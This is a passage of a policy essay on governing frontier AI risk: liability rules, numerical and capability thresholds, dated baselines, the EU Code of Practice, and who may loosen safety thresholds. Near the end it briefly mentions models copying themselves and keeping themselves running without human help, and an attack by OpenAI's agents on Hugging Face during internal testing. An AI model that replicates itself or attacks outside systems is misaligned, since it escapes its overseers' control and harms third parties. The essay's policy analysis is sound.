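A developer that lowers its safeguards to match a competitor may be easier to sue than one that never had them. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognised a risk and introduced a safeguard can hardly argue later that the risk was unforeseeable. Its own records would also show that the safeguard was feasible and what it cost, which are among the hardest things for a plaintiff to prove.

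The developer could still argue that its decision made no difference, because the attacker would have used the competitor's model. Courts usually apply a "but-for" test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Williams and colleagues answer with an analogy about asbestos. A worker is exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even if its own mine had been safe. If courts accepted this argument from all five owners, none would be liable, so some jurisdictions hold each of them responsible.

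The analogy fits best when several models contributed to one harm, for example when an attacker used two of them together. It fits less well if the attacker used only developer A's model but could have used B's, because all five mines exposed the worker. A's position may be even worse in that case, since courts do not normally excuse someone who supplied the means of a crime just because another supplier was available. A could better argue that the attacker, not A, was responsible, but the more clearly A had foreseen such attacks, the weaker that defence would be. Williams and colleagues do not attempt a full legal analysis, and no court seems to have decided such a case about AI.

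If this kind of liability makes a company easier to sue over risks it has written down, its lawyers may advise it to write down less, or to avoid adopting safeguards it might later want to remove. US evidence rules address a related problem by generally preventing plaintiffs from using improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. They offer no similar protection to a company that weakened its safeguards before an accident.

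### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer could not escape liability by showing that everyone else was equally careless. If a $50,000 precaution prevents $80,000 of expected harm, but common practice leads jurors to value its benefit at only $40,000, a company can skip it under negligence and pay nothing when the accident happens. Under strict liability, skipping the precaution adds $80,000 to the company's expected damages, so the company saves money by taking it.

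Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for this approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil thinks negligence is too narrow for AI because courts would look for a specific precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system safe, there may be no such precaution, and courts are unlikely to call the decision to build the system negligent. Weil wants courts to treat the development of dangerous AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that developers pay for the harm even when they followed the best available practice.

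Damages after a catastrophe would come too late, and no company could pay them. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a one in a million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $1 million to the expected harm. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for the smaller accident, because the smaller accident happens only one time in 100.

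Such awards would be difficult under current US law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, as they would in this example. The court would also have to estimate the chance of the disaster, which nobody knows how to measure. If it put the chance at one in 100 million instead, the extra damages would be $1 million.

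Strict liability also makes a company pay for the harm it causes without limiting how much harm it may cause. If the precaution cost $100,000 instead of $50,000, the company would do better to skip it and pay the damages. That is reasonable for damaged property, but less so for deaths. A company that could not pay for a disaster would have too little reason to prevent one, even if the law required it to carry insurance.

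Another objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while receiving only part of the benefit. If a medical model prevents $100 million worth of illness, causes $20 million in injuries and earns its developer $15 million, the developer would lose money under strict liability even though the model does far more good than harm. Developers might also withdraw useful products or leave the market to foreign companies and publishers of open-weights models, who would be harder for victims to sue. These objections are stronger against strict liability for everyday errors than against strict liability for the much rarer dangers Weil has in mind.

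## How can an absolute threshold be set and kept?

A regulator could set an absolute threshold for AI today by fixing a measurable level of capability or a baseline tied to a date. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be more direct, but nobody can yet estimate that probability well. Whether a threshold lasts depends mostly on who may change it, and for now developers can change their own.

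### How safe is safe enough?

One way to choose an acceptable level of risk is to look at the risks people already live with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr (1969) compared the accidental deaths technologies caused with the benefits they brought. He reasoned that society had arrived at acceptable balances "empirically by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". On this view, people would have restricted or improved a technology that killed too many people for the benefits it offered. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and Cohen contrast this approach, which infers preferences from recorded statistics, with surveys that ask people directly.

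Starr's approach turns whatever people tolerate into the standard. Suppose AI agents destroy the files of 500 in every million users each year, and no legislature acts. An analyst could conclude that this rate is acceptable. If it then rises to 800 and users are too resigned to complain, the analyst would have to accept that rate too. The inference works only if people know about the risk, have some way to reduce it and have had time to do so. Customers who stay with a breached company because they have no alternative do not meet those conditions. Starr recognized part of the problem when he warned that authorities or dogma can influence which risks the public accepts. If a catastrophe has never happened, people have also had no chance to learn about it through trial and error.

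The approach does less damage if a regulator uses it once and then keeps the result unchanged, as British regulators roughly did with the aircraft limit of one in a billion.

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge the present risks of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Participants could call each risk too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth the cost. They called the risk acceptable in 40 percent of the judgements and thought it could be higher in 10 percent. In the other half they wanted the activity to be safer, so people can evidently live with a risk without finding it acceptable.

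Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time participants wanted more safety in only 26 percent of the judgements and found the risk acceptable in 66 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that many of the activities had become safer than that standards had fallen, though standards may have fallen, as the idea of ambient insecurity would predict. US firearm deaths, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The 1978 participants were also a liberal, environmentally minded group, who may have been stricter than most people.

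Surveys like this can show that people want less risk than they bear, but the answers are too erratic to convert directly into exact limits. In 2013, participants who had first rated the risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer on average, while those who had first rated the benefits wanted it to be 7 times safer. The first group was nearly content with the present risk of handguns, even though they had rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list.

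### A numerical risk limit

The most direct absolute standard is a limit on the probability of a particular harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Safety engineers commonly require a company to reduce risks between two such limits as far as reasonably practicable.

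To apply such a limit to AI, a regulator would have to divide it among models. Suppose it tolerates a one in 10,000 chance per year that AI causes a disaster killing more than 1,000 people, and 20 frontier models are in use. The regulator keeps half of this allowance in reserve for errors and for dangers nobody has thought of. Splitting the remaining one in 20,000 equally among the models gives each a limit of one in 400,000 per year. If there are four known routes to disaster and each model's limit is split equally among them, the limit for each route is one in 1.6 million per year.

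In general, the limit per model is p = (1 − r) × P / n, where P is the tolerated yearly probability, r the share in reserve and n the number of models. The models' combined risk stays within the allowance even if their failures are linked, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. (A disaster that takes two models working together would still have to count against somebody's share.)

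The limit per model depends on how many models there are. If the number doubles to 40, the regulator can halve every developer's limit or let the total risk double. Similarly, if one developer exceeds its share, the regulator can require the others to become safer or let the total rise. A fixed limit per model therefore fixes the total only if someone also counts the models and enforces the limit on all of them.

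Testers would have to estimate the risk from smaller pieces to check such a limit. They couldn't do it by waiting for disasters, because 95 percent confidence would require about 1.2 million years of use without one, added up across similar models.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends doing this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. When analysts get new evidence about one part of the network, they can update the rest. A network for phishing (attacks that use deceptive messages) might link the quality of AI-written messages to the share of people they fool, and that share to the money lost.

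Analysts can start with an expert's estimate and treat it as if it came from a small number of trials. Suppose an expert expects AI-written phishing messages to fool 20 percent of people, and the analysts count this as 2 successes in 10 trials. If the messages then fool 20 of 40 people in a real test, the new estimate is 22 out of 50, or 44 percent. Data would soon outweigh the expert's opinion on phishing, but there would be hardly any data on an engineered pandemic, so that estimate would stay close to the original guess.

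### A capability threshold

Developers can test what a model can do, and a few have put numbers in their capability thresholds. The coding company Magic sets its cyber threshold partly at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* could not establish why.

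Most thresholds instead rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a developer can interpret more loosely as its models improve. They are also yes-or-no tests, so a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

Even a precise capability threshold is only a proxy for risk. Suppose two models both cut an attacker's costs tenfold, but one developer gives its model to 50 vetted security companies while the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same threshold, but the second is far more dangerous. The risk also falls if hospitals and power companies repair their systems, even though the models stay the same. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers struggle to work out how strong safeguards need to be when they do not connect a threshold to a specific kind of harm.

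Developers partly deal with this through their second judgement, about whether the model is safe enough with its safeguards, but the criteria for that are usually vaguer. A developer could make them measurable, for example by promising not to release a model until outside experts had tried for 1,000 hours to get dangerous help from it and failed. That would still test the safeguards rather than the total risk, but outsiders could see whether the model had passed.

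### A baseline tied to a date

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 uses a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI gives no date in its tiers for cyberattacks. The lowest of these covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", so the baseline moves as those resources change.

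Anthropic's policy has a fixed baseline in a footnote. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons applies if a model can replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. In the footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

These baselines prevent drift, but they get harder to use over time. A proper test needs a comparison group with only the old tools. By 2030, most biology students will have learned with AI, and some of the old tools will no longer exist. Nearly every new model might also exceed a 2021 baseline, so the threshold would no longer help a regulator decide which models need the most attention.

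A developer could avoid part of this problem by testing the comparison group once and keeping the result. If novices with 2021 tools complete 10 percent of a set of laboratory tasks, that figure can serve as the baseline as long as the tasks remain relevant. The developer must then decide how far above 10 percent is too far. Neither company has published a number for this in these documents.

### What the EU requires

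The European Union requires developers to have criteria for acceptable risk, but largely lets them choose the level. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers must apply their criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for models that become more capable after testing, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, stop the release or withdraw the model.

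The Code does not prescribe a unit of risk. A developer may describe a risk as "moderate" or "critical", place it in a matrix of likelihood and impact, or give ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros. Two developers can therefore both comply even if no one can compare their levels of risk.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin. OpenAI says it includes one, and gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule that out. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, as a non-inferiority trial puts it on the maker of a new drug. But OpenAI does not say how large a margin it uses when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

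The Code also lets developers do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI lists this as one reason not to update its report on a model's risks, which it otherwise considers doing every six months. The reference model must have an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could not use this provision to match a careless competitor's standards. The comparison the Code appears to allow for security measures, discussed earlier, is looser because it concerns whether an equally capable model is already easy to obtain.

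The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No such fine seems to be public yet. The hardest case for the Commission would be a developer that carefully followed its own criteria but had set them too low.

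### Why nobody has agreed on the criteria

One obstacle to setting an absolute threshold is lack of data. Loss of control, for example, has no relevant history from which to estimate a probability. Another obstacle is comparing different kinds of harm. There may be plenty of cases of discrimination or privacy violations, but no obvious unit for comparing them with deaths or financial losses.

Even if developers could measure each risk, they would still have to decide how to combine them. A single unacceptable risk might rule out a model, or the developer might be allowed to offset it with extra safety elsewhere, as French rail rules permit within limits. Ziosi and colleagues find that, in their frameworks, developers mostly judge each risk separately and often do not explain how they reach an overall decision.

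Developers could at least apply their thresholds consistently and include safety margins now, without new science. Ziosi and colleagues treat the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria as a failure to put existing methods into practice. They see a deeper conflict between AI practice and established risk management over how to link the criteria to actual harm.

The acceptable level also depends partly on values. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, writes that the final decision on risks and benefits needs public debate and input from many groups. Engineers can estimate how many people a model might harm, but they cannot determine from that estimate how much harm would be acceptable in exchange for new medicines.

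### Who could hold the line?

Four kinds of body could maintain a threshold. They differ in who may change it and in how much evidence a change requires.

| Body | Who may change the threshold | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: Anthropic | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Publication of the differences; no set standard of evidence |
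| Developer: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The company, in a process its legal team oversees | For material changes, a justification within 30 days and presentation to a board committee and the Irish subsidiary's board |
| Industry agreement | The members, under rules they would have to write | Measurements that all members accept |
| Outside auditor | Normally whoever wrote the threshold, not the auditor | The auditor needs enough access to judge whether a model meets it |
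| Regulator | The agency, within its legal powers | Usually public reasons and evidence that can survive a court challenge |

A developer knows its models best and can correct a mistake quickly, but the people who decide whether to loosen a threshold also bear the commercial cost of keeping it. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, saying it had proved difficult to define in practice. Both revisions may have been improvements, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a change corrects the threshold or weakens it when the same company writes the threshold, tests the model and approves the change.

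An industry agreement would remove some of the pressure to follow a careless competitor. The Frontier Model Forum thinks a single developer may be unable to sustain a permanently fixed standard without industry-wide or international standards. But the developers in an agreement would need a way to punish any that broke it. Payment card companies can enforce their shared security standard because merchants need to accept cards, whereas AI developers have no comparable power over one another. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits does not solve this problem, and competition law could restrict what developers may agree to.

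Outside auditors can check a developer's claims, but their independence depends on who hires them. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the auditor could examine, and could sometimes block a negative report. Possible remedies include pooled funding, a list of auditors that a regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also need more access to a model than the ability to send it questions, because such tests miss some dangers.

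Anthropic has adopted some of these protections. Its external reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they may publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic has to commission a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out important information. The reviewers comment on the company's decision but cannot overrule it.

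A regulator is the only one of these bodies that could bind every developer selling in its market, including those that never agreed to a threshold. Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. But regulators may lack staff who understand the technology, and legislators can weaken their powers, as New York's did when they removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous models from the RAISE Act. Courts can make developers pay for harm under liability law, but mostly after it has happened.

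A regulator could begin without a perfect number. It could follow the US Clean Air Act, under which regulators start from the best existing performance and then check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Auditors could test models against the threshold, and developers could supply the evidence. None of the three could then loosen the threshold alone.

### The case against rigid thresholds

A precise limit can make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose the limit is one in 400,000 per year, and two competent teams estimate a model's risk at one in a million and one in 10,000. The model passes on the first estimate and fails on the second, so a developer could pass by choosing the team with the lower estimate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide this kind of uncertainty. A regulator could require the model to pass on the more pessimistic credible estimate, but then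 it might have to reject every frontier model. Some people would consider that too strict, and others would say it accurately reflects how little anyone knows.

Early thresholds can also be wrong. In 2023, Anthropic planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and keep itself running without human help. In October 2024, it made this threshold a checkpoint for further testing, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not need its ASL-3 protections. If the original threshold had been law, Anthropic might have spent years guarding against the wrong danger. Anthropic also now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", since better safeguards may replace those listed.

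But flexibility lets a developer relax a standard just as it starts to matter. In May 2025, the month it released its first model with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard already excluded sophisticated insiders working for a highly capable state, and the change excluded all other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such a theft would not add much to the relevant risks. That may be correct, but a company under pressure to release a model could make the same argument even if the argument were wrong.

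The last objection is that careful developers lose ground to those outside the rule. This is a serious problem if one company adopts a threshold alone, but a smaller one if a regulator applies it to every model sold in a large market. Developers could still publish open-weights models from other countries, or use powerful models internally without selling them. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies often use their most advanced models internally first, where outsiders know less about how they decide what is safe. A threshold that applied only when a model went on sale would miss incidents during internal use, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face during an internal test.

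These objections support clear rules for changing a threshold more than they support having no threshold. A regulator could let developers tighten a threshold immediately, but require anyone loosening it to show that the harm was less likely or less severe than people had thought. The old threshold would apply until the regulator accepted the evidence, and a competitor's lower standard would not count as evidence. Under this rule, Anthropic could have made its 2024 change if it had shown that self-copying models were less dangerous than it had feared. It could not have dropped its general commitment in 2026 on the grounds that competitors might not keep to the same standard.
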